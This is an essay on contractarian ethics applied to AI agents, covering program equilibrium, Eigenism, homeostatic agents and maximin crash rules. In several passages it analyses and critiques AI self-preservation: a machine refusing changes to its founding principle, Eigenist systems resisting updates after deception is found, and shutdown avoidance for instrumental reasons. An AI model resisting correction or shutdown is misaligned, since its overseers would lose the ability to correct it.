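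Danielson takes impartial self-constraint to be the mark of morality, and his winner, the reciprocal cooperator, does constrain itself with anyone who makes cooperation conditional. Its harshness can also be defended. Among constrained maximisers, unconditional cooperators do as well as anybody, so they could multiply by chance, and the first defector to arrive would then earn 5 from each of them. Reciprocal cooperators keep the number of unconditional cooperators small, which limits what a defector can gain.

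I don't think this defence is enough. The unconditional cooperator gets 0 from the encounter, less than the 1 it would have got if both had defected, so the gain isn't mutual. The victim, which could be a firm that deals honestly with everybody on principle, would never agree to this. The other parties might, because a rule that permits exploiting unconditional cooperators doesn't harm them, and a party that will cooperate anyway can't back up an objection by threatening to defect. Most people would call this conduct taking advantage of someone.

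The result is awkward for Gauthier, who defended constraint on the grounds that it benefits the agent. If a rational agent should have whichever disposition benefits it most, it should be the kind that exploits trusting partners rather than the kind that does not. Replacing the original constrained maximiser with a stricter one that also refuses to deal with exploiters does not solve the problem. The stricter agent scores 8 in the tournament because it forgoes cooperation with the reciprocal cooperator, which still wins with 10.

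### Cooperation through source code

Danielson's agents have to work out what their partners will do. A cruder method avoids the endless loop. Suppose each purchasing agent runs a program that sends true figures if the partner's program text is identical to its own, and false figures otherwise. If B runs this program, A gets 3 by running it too and at most 1 by running anything else, because B then sends false figures. The same holds for B, so neither firm gains by switching to another program, even though the agents deal only once and no one punishes anybody. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pairing a program equilibrium.

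The logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma still holds in program equilibrium, but B's action depends on A's program, so A cannot change its program and still rely on B's honesty. However, an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two cooperative programs defect against each other. Program equilibrium also allows the same unfair deals as the folk theorem, such as one in which A is always honest and B is honest only half the time.

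The cooperators that Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues described in 2014 use proofs instead of comparing texts. One such program searches for a formal proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two of these programs can cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting on the other, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a suitable proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X, it can also prove X itself.

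Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate". If X had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, making X true. This reasoning can itself be written as a formal proof, so by the theorem X is provable. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if two programmers wrote them in quite different ways. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no partner can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will too.

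Such a program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. A designer can add a second test that requires a proof, in a slightly stronger proof system, that the partner would defect against an unconditional defector. That version exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's winner does. So reading the partner's code more rigorously doesn't remove the moral problem, and the designer still has to choose which tests to include.

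Real programs cannot search for a proof forever, and if they stop too early, both sides defect. A language model can instead read a partner's code and predict what it will do without a proof, even when the code is too messy for anyone to find one. But the prediction can be wrong, and a partner can write code to mislead the model, so *p* and *q* matter again. Any method also needs some assurance that the program shown is the one that will act.

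If the two agents are copies of one program and must make the same choice, even though neither reads the other, they can only get 3 each or 1 each, so cooperating looks better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this to imperfect copies. If *c* is the probability that the partner makes the same choice, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects 3*c* from cooperating and *c* + 5(1 − *c*) from defecting, so it should cooperate when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The opposing argument is that A's choice does not cause B's, and A gets more by defecting whatever B does. Philosophers remain divided between the two. Programs that read each other avoid the dispute because the partner's move does depend on what kind of program it is facing.

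### Whether it is rational to act on the disposition

The most serious objection to Gauthier concerns the last step of his argument, and David Hume's example of two grain farmers illustrates it. "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow," one reflects, and each would gain from the other's help. Suppose the second farmer promises to return the favour, and the first believes him and spends the day working in his field. Once that harvest is in, the second farmer gets 3 if he helps his neighbour tomorrow and 5 if he stays at home. It may have been worth his while to be the sort of person who goes, since otherwise nobody would have helped him. But Gauthier still has to explain what reason he has to go now that he has had the help.

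According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier answers that the farmer has been using the wrong theory of rational conduct. An agent who accepts a theory of constrained maximisation does better than one who accepts the theory that one should always maximise, so Gauthier concludes that agents should accept the first theory. He means that the theory is correct, not just that it would be useful to believe.

Darwall compares this step with *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit denies that useful dispositions make the resulting acts rational. In one of Parfit's cases, an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug was an excellent idea, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, Gauthier has shown, at most, that people can benefit from becoming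 agents who sometimes act against reason.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle challenges an earlier point in the argument. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on the intention and is made before the afternoon, so by then they gain nothing by drinking. Someone who can see this at midnight seems unable to form the intention, however much they want the money. If so, a straightforward maximiser cannot become a constrained one just by noticing that the change would be to its advantage.

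Some game theorists reject this whole approach. Mutual cooperation is never a stable outcome in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ken Binmore among those who have argued that such a problem has no solution. An agent that can bind itself beforehand has an extra move, so it is playing a different game. I think this objection is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because Gauthier can accept that his agents are playing a different game and ask how they come to have the extra move.

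McClennen tries to answer this with what he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, picks the best available one, and carries it out without reconsidering at each step. The resolute farmer compares "get help and return it" (3) with "get no help" (1), and he returns the help because the plan requires it. A farmer who reconsiders every morning would stay at home when his turn came. He and his neighbour can both foresee this, so the neighbour doesn't help him and he ends up with 1. It seems strange to call the second farmer more rational when he does worse by his own standards and can see why.

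The critic can reply that getting help and then staying at home is also a plan, and it is worth 5. McClennen's farmer can rule it out only if the neighbour would see through it. The argument therefore depends on translucency again, and it gives the farmer no reason to be resolute where deception is easy. Others have added that even if an agent was right to adopt constrained maximisation, it would be right to drop it once its partner had cooperated.

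If acts are rational whenever they come from a disposition worth having, the same should hold for carrying out a ruinous threat. Suppose a purchasing agent announces that it will wipe both firms' stock records if it ever receives a false figure. The threat may work so well that nobody sends one, which would make the disposition profitable. Then a clerk makes a typing error. Wiping the records now would ruin both firms and achieve nothing, yet the principle that justifies the farmer's trip to the field seems to justify this too. Writers on nuclear deterrence are familiar with this problem, and it is a strong reason to judge acts separately from the dispositions behind them.

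Moehler reports that by 2013 Gauthier had changed the position he held in 1986. Moehler's own contractarianism does not rely on people being able to commit themselves, and assumes that in serious conflicts they will decide opportunistically, case by case.

How much of this applies to machines depends on how the machine chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing for designing agents than for advising players. Others can ask why they should expect a player to carry out an announced intention, but a fixed program that returns favours cannot reconsider later. The toxin puzzle is no obstacle either, because a programmer installs the disposition and the machine doesn't have to form the intention itself. A partner who only wants to know whether the machine will return a favour has little reason to care whether doing so is rational.

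A system that reasons about its situation is closer to Hume's farmer, because it can notice that it has already received the help and that keeping the agreement is now against its interests. A designer could try to make the disposition impossible to revise, but that would also lock in a bad disposition, such as one to carry out the threat to wipe the records. And if the firm chose the disposition because it served the firm, the machine's own self-interest may have played no part. The philosophical route requires the machine, on reflection, to endorse the constraint, and the arguments above give it good reason to do so only when others can see what it has endorsed.

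### What a partner can read in a trained network

Programs in the style of Danielson's consist of a few lines, including the rule that decides whether they cooperate. A large neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted, so a partner could inspect every weight and still find no line about keeping agreements. Researchers can connect some patterns inside a network with some kinds of behaviour, but they are far from being able to determine by inspection what it would do with a given partner under a given temptation, let alone prove it.

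Comparing texts is the easiest method to carry over to neural networks, since it only requires checking whether two networks have the same weights. But agents with identical weights can still behave differently. Two firms can run the same language model with different instructions, with one firm telling it to be candid and the other telling it to protect profit margins. A partner would also have to inspect the instructions and anything the system has stored from earlier work, and inspect them again whenever the firm changed them.

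That leaves running the network and watching what it does, which is also how Danielson's programs examined one another. Suppose a partner gets a copy of the network and runs it through 300 trial exchanges, and it never lies. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out only a lying rate above about 1%, since a network that lied 1% of the time would pass the test about one time in twenty. The test also covers only the kinds of exchange tried, which may not include a deal large enough to be worth cheating on.

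Trained networks are therefore translucent at best, which is the condition Gauthier assumed, so his inequality can be used to estimate what imperfect tests can achieve. If a test passes 90% of honest agents and 5% of dishonest ones, then *p* is 0.81, *q* is 0.05, and the ratio is about 16. At that ratio, constraint would be the better strategy even if only one agent in twenty were honest. But these figures hold only if nobody has built a dishonest agent to pass the test. If dishonest agents learn what the test measures and half of them pass, the ratio falls to 1.62, and at these payoffs constraint is no longer the better strategy in any population.

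## Widening what counts as the machine's own interest

Penalties keep a selfish agent honest only if partners catch enough lies, and Gauthier's argument works only if they can recognise an agent that keeps agreements. A designer could avoid relying on either condition by changing what the agent wants, so that harm to the other party is also a loss to the agent. The agent would then have a reason to be honest even when nobody could detect a lie.

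The purchasing agents' payoffs show how strong this concern has to be. Suppose A counts its own payoff in full and adds B's payoff multiplied by a weight *c*. If B is honest, A gets 3 + 3*c* for honesty and 5 for lying, so honesty is better for A once *c* exceeds 2/3. If B lies, A gets 5*c* for honesty and 1 + *c* for lying, so honesty is better once *c* exceeds 1/4. Moderate concern for others, with *c* between these two values, is not enough to produce fair dealing. At *c* = 0.5, A lies to an honest partner but tells the truth to a liar, because honesty toward a liar lowers A's own payoff by only 1 and raises B's by 4.

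### Layers of self-preservation

In *Survival Egoism*, a 2019 manuscript, Castiglione Ferrari looks for the source of such concern in the structure of the human mind. He thinks people are fundamentally self-interested and came to care about others because groups survived better than individuals. The deepest layer protects a person's body, mind and children. These can conflict, and he expects most parents to put a child's survival before their own. The next layer is family and close friends, followed by neighbours, city, country and finally humanity. People also want their inventions and ideas to outlive them, as a kind of intellectual offspring. When layers conflict, the inner ones usually take priority, though the order and size of the layers vary from person to person.

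Castiglione Ferrari wants designers to copy this structure in machines but replace the principle at its base. The machine might start from Asimov's laws, or from putting humanity before itself, instead of from its own survival. He argues that an intelligent being will eventually get around a rule imposed from outside, but will not want to escape the principle that made it what it is. Even if it could rewrite that principle, it would refuse, because the change would amount to the death of its present self.

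Replacing survival with another founding principle weakens the analogy with people. Castiglione Ferrari says the outer layers grew in humans because other people were useful for survival. If the machine keeps survival at its base, its concern for humans should shrink as they become less useful, which is the fear he sets out to remove. If it starts from a different principle, the human case gives little reason to expect the same layers to grow. The designer would still have to install that principle, which Castiglione Ferrari assumes is possible without describing how. His argument for stability also implies that a machine that regards any change to its founding principle as death will resist correction when its designers have chosen badly.

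### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, derives the concern from a theory of identity. A program can run as a thousand copies or carry on with half its memories gone, so an all-or-nothing idea of the self fits it poorly. Hendrycks follows Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival comes in degrees, and treats a self as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that several beings can carry to different extents. An agent *u* should then aim for the highest value of

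S*ᵤ* = Σ *cᵤ*(*i*) · *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of being *i* and *cᵤ*(*i*) is its connectedness to the agent, roughly the share of the agent's pattern that *i* carries. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks that the right weights lie in between.

Suppose an act makes the agent lose 2 and a person gain 10, and the agent's weight for itself is 1. If its connectedness to the person, *c*, is 0.3, the person's gain counts as 3, so the agent acts. If *c* is 0.05, the gain counts as only 0.5, so it doesn't. The agent acts when *c* is greater than 0.2, which is its loss divided by the person's gain. The biologist W. D. Hamilton used the same inequality, with genetic relatedness in place of connectedness, to explain why animals make sacrifices for their kin.

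Rare information connects beings more than common information. In the simplest version of the theory, the pattern consists of independent pieces, and everyone who carries a piece shares the credit for it equally. Knowing English therefore connects two beings hardly at all, while a conversation that only they remember connects them a good deal. Hendrycks infers that a model serving hundreds of millions of people in the same generic way has no stake in any of them. He wants systems to build long, private histories with particular people, so that losing one of those people would mean losing part of the system. He calls this identity engineering and counts personalisation and privacy as safety measures.

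The measure tracks what two beings share, but sharing something is not always a good reason for either to care about the other. For example, a blackmailer who alone knows somebody's secret carries a rare piece of that person's pattern. Hendrycks acknowledges that there may be better measures of connectedness.

### Strangers and copies

Hendrycks estimates how connected a representative person is to themselves and to others, using rough figures for factors such as time spent together and shared memories. Dividing the person's connectedness to themselves by their connectedness to somebody else gives the smallest benefit to the other that would justify a cost of 1 to the person.

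| Who benefits | Connectedness | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self | 0.577 | 1 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 6.2 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 6.8 |
| Close AI companion | 0.070 | 8.2 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 29 |
| Acquaintance | 0.00011 | about 5,200 |
| Stranger abroad | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | about 900 billion |

With these weights, nobody would give up 2 units of benefit to give their own child 10. Two spouses in the purchasing agents' position would both lie, since each gives the other's interests about 0.16 of the weight they give their own. The family dog has more weight than all 300 million strangers of the same culture combined, and one's child has about seventeen times the weight of all 7.8 billion strangers abroad combined. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, and one spouse's gain is often the other's too because they share a household. But the tiny weights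 for strangers don't depend on the particular estimates, because billions of people share whatever a stranger has in common with the agent.

Hendrycks gives other reasons for the agent to treat strangers decently. A policy can affect millions of them at once, so even a small weight on each adds up. Harming them brings blame and loss of standing. Future communities may also be able to preserve or restore minds, and would have reason to exclude destructive ones, so Hendrycks suggests acting as if the future will find out. This answers Glaucon's ring, but it makes the argument depend on detection again. It also fits badly with the rest of the theory, in which connectedness fades over time, because the punishment would fall on a distant successor the agent cares less about.

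A strong tie to one person can make an agent more dangerous to others. A purchasing agent bonded to its firm's owner has an extra reason to send false figures to the other firm, because the owner benefits from them. Hendrycks expects AI systems with different companions to unite against any attack on humanity, since each would have someone to protect. That may be right about an attack on everyone, but such ties don't help when the companions' interests conflict.

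Copies make less difference to an Eigenist system than they would to an egoist one. If a thousand identical instances are running, each has a thousandth of the credit for the pattern. If 999 are shut down, the last has all the credit, and the total stays the same as long as that instance is as well off as before. Such a system would have little reason to resist an ordinary shutdown while its pattern survived elsewhere. But Hendrycks expects it to resist updates that erase its distinct memories or alter its character, and a developer who discovers that a system has been deceiving people might need to make that kind of change.

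The same arithmetic can weaken the system's tie to people. Suppose a system's pattern has ten equal pieces, six that it alone holds and four that it shares with one person. The system's connectedness to itself is 0.8 and to the person 0.2. It would refuse an act that benefited it by 1 and harmed the person by 5, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Now suppose nine identical instances are running. The person is one of ten holders of the shared pieces, so the person's connectedness drops to 0.04 and the instances together have 0.96. If the act benefits each instance by 1 and still harms the person by 5, the total is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.76, so the system should go ahead, even though the shared history and the harm are unchanged. Developers could prevent this by letting only one instance hold the memories, but they usually run popular systems as many copies.

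### Agents that must keep themselves in balance

Some researchers start from bodily needs instead of identity. Living things keep internal states such as temperature and energy within the range that life requires, a process called homeostasis. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio applied this idea to designing robots with something like feelings. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) used simulations to study when agents with such needs would help each other.

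Each agent has a drive D, a number that grows as its internal state moves away from a set point. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in D, so it learns to do whatever brings its state back to the set point. In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent that does not eat has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry at each step. The run ends if either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row.

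Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food:

- It had no information about its partner and no stake in its partner's state.
- It could see whether its partner was hungry.
- It could not see this, but half of its partner's drive counted towards its own: D = D(self) + 0.5 D(partner).
- It could see its partner's state and also had the shared drive.

The first two versions seldom passed food, and their partners starved. The other two kept both agents alive for long periods. The version with only the shared drive passed food often and indiscriminately, while the version that could also see its partner's state passed food when the partner needed it.

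The payoffs explain the difference. Hunger raises an agent's drive by about 2.9 in this simulation. When a well-fed agent passes food to a hungry partner, it risks going hungry itself, which raises its own expected drive by about 0.29. An agent with the shared drive also counts half of its partner's relief, or about 1.5, while an agent without it counts none. For an agent looking one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 on the partner's drive would be enough to make passing the food worthwhile.

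The pattern also held in a two-dimensional world where both agents could gather food and either might have an accident that left it unable to move. Each might later need the other's help, so mutual insurance was possible, but agents without the shared drive still did not learn to help. An agent that knew exactly how hungry its partner was let it starve, which counts against the hope that a system will become kind just by understanding people better.

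In those simulations the agents had direct access to their partners' internal states, which real agents don't have. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an outward expression made of five numbers generated from its internal state. The agent with the food learned to infer its own state from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's. Yoshida and Man tested this in a small world where the agent had to carry food from one end of a row to the other. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average, and gives a range where they tried two ways of showing the agent its partner's state.

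| Decoder | Sees partner's state | Shared drive | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 342–356 | 2,147 | 2,625–2,812 |
| Untrained | 295–368 | 1,628 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so agents that only saw their partners' states barely helped them survive. The second row shows that agents with a shared drive kept their partners alive much longer than agents without that drive, even when an untrained decoder gave them meaningless estimates, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and do not explain it. A partner's survival is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood its need.

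The decoder worked because both agents expressed their internal states in exactly the same way. A machine could not learn what human distress looks like by studying its own expressions. The simulated partners also could not pretend to be hungry, whereas people and other programs could exaggerate their needs to get more help.

Homeostasis also contributed less to sharing in the experiments than the name suggests. Agents that looked after only their own balance did not share food, and those that shared did so because the researchers had added half of the partner's drive to theirs. A designer could add a term for somebody else's wellbeing to the goals of an agent with no bodily needs or wish to survive.

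### Whether AI systems will want to survive, and whether they should

A designer may not get to decide whether a system wants to survive. Hendrycks's older argument is that competition will instil this drive through natural selection. Developers and customers keep some systems and drop others, so systems that are good at getting themselves kept and copied become more common. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* goes further and assumes that selection will eventually matter more than anything developers build in at the start. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes the philosopher Brendan Kelter's related argument that the more influence AI systems have over the environment they share with people, the less beneficent selection will make them.

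The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, answers that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. That is true so far, but selection could still act on them in the future. Boudry and Friederich make the better reply that selection does not always favour selfishness. People plan which systems to build and keep, so even fierce market competition need not reward selfish traits. Dog breeders also select intensively, and most select for obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if highly capable systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. They therefore disagree with him mostly about who will do the selecting, and for how long.

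Another argument does not depend on selection. A purchasing agent cannot keep the warehouse stocked after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Hendrycks argues in *Eigenism* that a system wholly indifferent to shutdown would be worse at almost any lasting task. Whether current models behave this way is a question for experiments. The argument supports only a conditional wish to continue, though. If a better agent were ready to take over the warehouse, the old one would have no reason to object unless it also valued survival for its own sake.

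That difference matters for anyone thinking of deliberately adding a survival drive. The main attraction is that an agent with something to lose can respond to threats and promises, including the promise of a legal right to go on existing. Bodily needs may be less safe than they seem, though. Unlike open-ended goals, they can be satisfied, and in the world where Yoshida and Man's agent carried food, too much energy was as bad as too little. But an agent that looks ahead has to secure tomorrow's energy as well as today's, and there is no obvious point at which it has secured enough. Castiglione Ferrari thinks that people, once safe from immediate danger, likewise seek wealth, influence and knowledge to get as far from extinction as possible.

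A survival drive also creates a new conflict, because developers need to be able to switch a system off. A designer who can make a system care about people gains little by first making it fear them. Adding the drive makes more sense when the designer cannot make the system care about others and needs another way to influence it, but then nothing would widen the drive to include the interests of others.

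### Butler's argument

Hendrycks writes that "morality is extended self-interest", and Castiglione Ferrari finds self-interest behind nearly everything people do. In his account, someone who helps others without any obvious need is trying to impress them, to learn something or to feel useful, and pity is partly relief at being better off. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, replied to an earlier form of this view in sermons he published in 1726.

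1. Every desire belongs to the person who has it, and that person is the one who feels satisfied when it succeeds.
2. If this were enough to make a desire selfish, all action would be selfish, including the revenge of someone who ruins himself to hurt an enemy. The word would no longer separate one kind of conduct from another.
3. What matters is the object of the desire. Hunger is a desire for food, and compassion is a desire for another person's relief.
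4. Self-love is a further desire, for one's own happiness. It needs the others, because someone who wanted nothing except happiness would have nothing to be happy about.

A desire isn't selfish merely because it is one's own, and concern for others is no more opposed to self-love than hunger is. So a machine's concern for people isn't selfish merely because designers made it one of the machine's own goals. Whether it is selfish depends on what the concern is for.

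Suppose the simulated agent with the food had a button that switched off its decoder, so that it no longer detected its partner's distress. If its goal is to relieve its own distress, pressing the button works as well as feeding the partner and is easier. The button would not help if its goal is to get the partner fed, because the partner would still starve. In the version with the decoder, the reward depends on the agent's own estimate of its partner's state, so training with such a button would favour pressing it. In the 2024 version, the reward depends on the partner's actual state, so pressing the button would gain the agent nothing. This difference matters to a designer who wants a machine to care about people and not just about its readings of them.

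An Eigenist agent would not press the button, because the formula adds up how others actually fare. Hendrycks also criticises the egoist who saves a child only to avoid grief. By Butler's test, then, much of the concern in Eigenism isn't self-interest unless the other person really is part of the agent. Hendrycks allows that one can use the formula without assuming this, and an agent with the same weights would then do the same things out of ordinary partial benevolence. But a designer who installs those weights gives the machine concern for others from the start, and so loses the main advantage of the contractarian approach, which is that it doesn't assume such concern.

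If identity sets the weights, some self-regard remains. For example, a woman's husband might develop severe dementia and lose his memories of their life together. He would then carry less of her pattern, so the formula would give his wellbeing less weight just when he needed her most. She might still look after him out of loyalty to the man he used to be, but most people would hope she also did it for the man he is now.

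## Moral rules taken from a hypothetical agreement

A machine that cares about people still needs a way to decide what to do when their interests conflict. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that it work out what the affected people would agree to, and act on that. The machine is not a party to this hypothetical agreement and has no stake in it, so its motive for following the agreed rules has to come from elsewhere.

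### Leben's test for moral theories

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) treats morality as the solution to the practical problem of how to cooperate when selfish choices would leave everyone worse off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One moral theory can therefore solve the problem better than another, just as one bridge design can be better than another. A good theory should lead people to cooperate in every such situation, and also give answers in dilemmas where any action harms somebody.

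Leben thinks that the usual theories fail this test. Suppose purchasing agent B would gain 1,000 instead of 5 by lying to an honest partner. A utilitarian who maximises the total would want A to stay honest and let B exploit it, since 1,000 is more than 6. Libertarians, who forbid only violations of rights, do badly in the stag hunt. A hunter who leaves to catch a hare takes nothing that belongs to his partner, but the stag escapes.

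Leben's own answer comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance. The veil hides their age, wealth, religion and anything else that distinguishes them, but not general facts about what humans need. Even a selfish person behind it has to consider everyone's interests, because she doesn't know which person she will turn out to be. Rawls argued that she would follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leben calls the theory Contractarianism, but it belongs with contractualism because the veil makes the parties equals. Their self-interest is used to derive a rule, and neither the machine nor any actual person needs to share it.

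Leben models an "ethics engine" on a chess program:

1. Identify the people affected and how much each has of the goods that everyone needs, such as life, health, opportunity and essential resources.
2. Predict what each available action would leave them with.
3. Work out each person's gain or loss, and if possible check with them how they rank the outcomes.
4. Choose by leximin. This is maximin with a rule for ties: if two actions are equally good for the worst-off person, compare the next worst-off, and so on.

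The third step can reverse the decision. In one of Leben's examples, two people start with 12 and 34 units. One action leaves them with 33 and 48, and another leaves them with 28 and 59. The first is better for whoever ends up with less (33 against 28), but the second is better for whoever gains less (16 against 14). Leben counts gains, so his engine picks the second. But it is hard to see why someone behind the veil would care more about how much she gained than about how well off she ended up.

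A hypothetical agreement can cover those who would be left out of a bargain for mutual gain. Leben includes young children, severely disabled people and animals by asking what they would accept if they could reason about it.

Leben also claims that leximin produces cooperation in every cooperation problem, which is too strong. Leximin does always rank a result that is better for everyone above the one that selfish play leads to, but it can rank a third result higher still. Suppose agent B has many other customers and does well whatever happens:

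| | B is honest | B lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is honest** | 3, 11 | 0, 12 |
| **A lies** | 4, 4 | 1, 10 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the outcome with the highest minimum payoff is the one where A lies and B is honest. B gets 4 there, though it could get 10 without an agreement. Measuring each agent's gain over what it would get without an agreement makes mutual honesty the best outcome. But the calculation then depends on B's stronger position, which the veil was supposed to hide.

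### One crash under three rules

Leben first applied maximin to car crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. Suppose a driverless car cannot avoid a crash that endangers its passenger and a cyclist. If it brakes in a straight line (option A), the passenger has a 0.99 chance of surviving and the cyclist 0.10. If it swerves (option B), the passenger has a 0.60 chance and the cyclist 0.40.

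| Rule | Option A | Option B | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin: the lowest chance | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Nash product: the chances multiplied | 0.099 | 0.24 | B |
| Sum: the chances added | 1.09 | 1.00 | A |

In 1,000 such crashes, option A would lead to about 910 deaths and option B to 1,000. If one person's survival doesn't affect the other's, the chance that both survive is the product of their individual chances, so somebody would die in about 901 crashes under A and 760 under B. Leben predicts that a maximin car would have fewer fatal collisions than one that minimises total harm. That is true in this case, although more people die under the maximin choice, B.

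The economist John Harsanyi accepted the idea of choosing from behind a veil but thought Rawls had drawn the wrong rule from it. He argued that someone who could be anyone should assume an equal chance of being each person and choose the option with the best average. In the crash, her chance of survival would then be 0.545 under A and 0.50 under B. If the only outcomes are living and dying, even the most cautious person wants the higher chance of living, so the caution that Rawls's defenders sometimes attribute to people behind the veil is no reason to pick B.

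Leben replies with a thicker veil that also hides how many people are in each position. Without those numbers nobody can calculate an average, so Leben thinks playing safe is the sensible choice. But the car knows that two people are involved. If the imaginary parties knew this too, they would see that playing safe gives each of them a lower chance of survival.

A better case for B starts from the fact that actual people don't have equal chances of being in either position. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car would always have the 0.10 chance. She can fairly object that the average improves at her expense. This argument depends on what people can justify to one another, not on what a gambler would choose behind a veil.

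Maximin can produce extreme cases of what she objects to. If a third option gave the cyclist 0.11 and the passenger 0.12, a car using maximin would choose it over option A, and the passenger would lose 87 percentage points so that the cyclist could gain one. In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) argues for rejecting Leben's approach.

The Nash product avoids this result because it is higher for option A (0.099) than for the third option (0.013). John Nash proposed it as the outcome that rational bargainers would reach, and his bargainers, unlike those of Rawls and Harsanyi, know who they are. The rule multiplies what each party gains compared with having no agreement, so a change is worth making if one party's gain is proportionally larger than the other's loss. Moving from A to B multiplies the cyclist's chance by 4 and the passenger's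 by about 0.61, so the product rises. The rule also doesn't require comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, because counting the passenger's gains in units a tenth of the size would multiply both products by ten and leave the choice unchanged.

Its weakness is that the result depends on what would happen without an agreement. The table assumes that both people would certainly die. If the passenger would instead have a 0.55 chance of surviving and the cyclist 0.05, the gains are 0.44 and 0.05 under A, and 0.05 and 0.35 under B. The products are then 0.022 and 0.0175, so A is chosen. The party with less to lose from having no deal gets more from the deal, which is realistic about bargaining but questionable as a rule for deciding who lives.

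### Which compromise people prefer

Philosophers usually argue for one of these rules by describing a case and appealing to their own intuitions. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead tested how well the rules match other people's intuitions. They asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or reduce the cost of a visit.

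In their main set of cases, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units. One proposal might give the groups 1, 101 and 101, and another might give each group 51. The first has a higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Some participants also saw charts whose areas matched the sums or whose volumes matched the products.

When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly favoured the product. Without charts, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Random guessing would give about 72 for each. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product and at most 38 matched the sum. Participants favoured the product even when they saw only the chart designed to represent the sum.

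The main cases are less informative about Rawls. A proposal that gives some group only 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while one that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. So with these three values, the proposal with the highest product never has a lower minimum than its rivals, and someone who only wanted to help the worst-off group would have looked like a supporter of the product. Moore and colleagues also compared the two rules directly and report a strong preference for the product. They cite earlier experiments in which people preferred even the sum to maximin. When the product and a sum with a penalty for inequality gave different answers, participants preferred the product, however large the penalty.

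Participants probably weren't multiplying. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses without charts chose it, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose even splits. Participants were judging shares of a benefit, so the results don't show that they would want a car to swerve in the crash above.

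The sum and the product seldom give different answers in existing collections of moral judgments. Moore and colleagues found that they disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases drawn from the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, and in 1,521 of 98,694 from a dataset of everyday dilemmas. They treat these figures as rough. A system that makes millions of decisions would still face many cases where the two rules disagree.

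The researchers also gave the task to language models. GPT-4, the most capable one they tested, favoured the product over the sum even more than people did. But in the main cases where both rules selected the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product.

### When to simulate a bargain

Working out what people would hypothetically agree to takes time and information, and a self-driving car may have too little of both just before a crash. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems use approximations that need less time and information when these are good enough. They think people do the same.

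The approximations vary in two ways. A system can simulate a negotiation among the affected people, or reuse the result of an earlier one, instead of bringing them together. The agreement can also cover a whole class of cases instead of a single case, either by fixing how much weight each person's welfare gets or by laying down a rule. A rule such as "Don't open other people's files" takes little effort to apply, and on this view it is a stored summary of what people would usually agree to. A system that treats the rule this way can also detect when the rule no longer serves its purpose.

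Levine and colleagues use the Nash product as their ideal. The system should choose the method *m* that maximises

E[∏ Δ*uᵢ*(*xₘ*) − C(*m*, *xₘ*)],

where *xₘ* is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*uᵢ* is person *i*'s gain compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Suppose that simulating a bargain costs 1 more than applying a rule and always gives the right answer. If a mistake would reduce the product by 100, the simulation is worth running whenever the rule has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost only 5, the chance has to exceed 20%.

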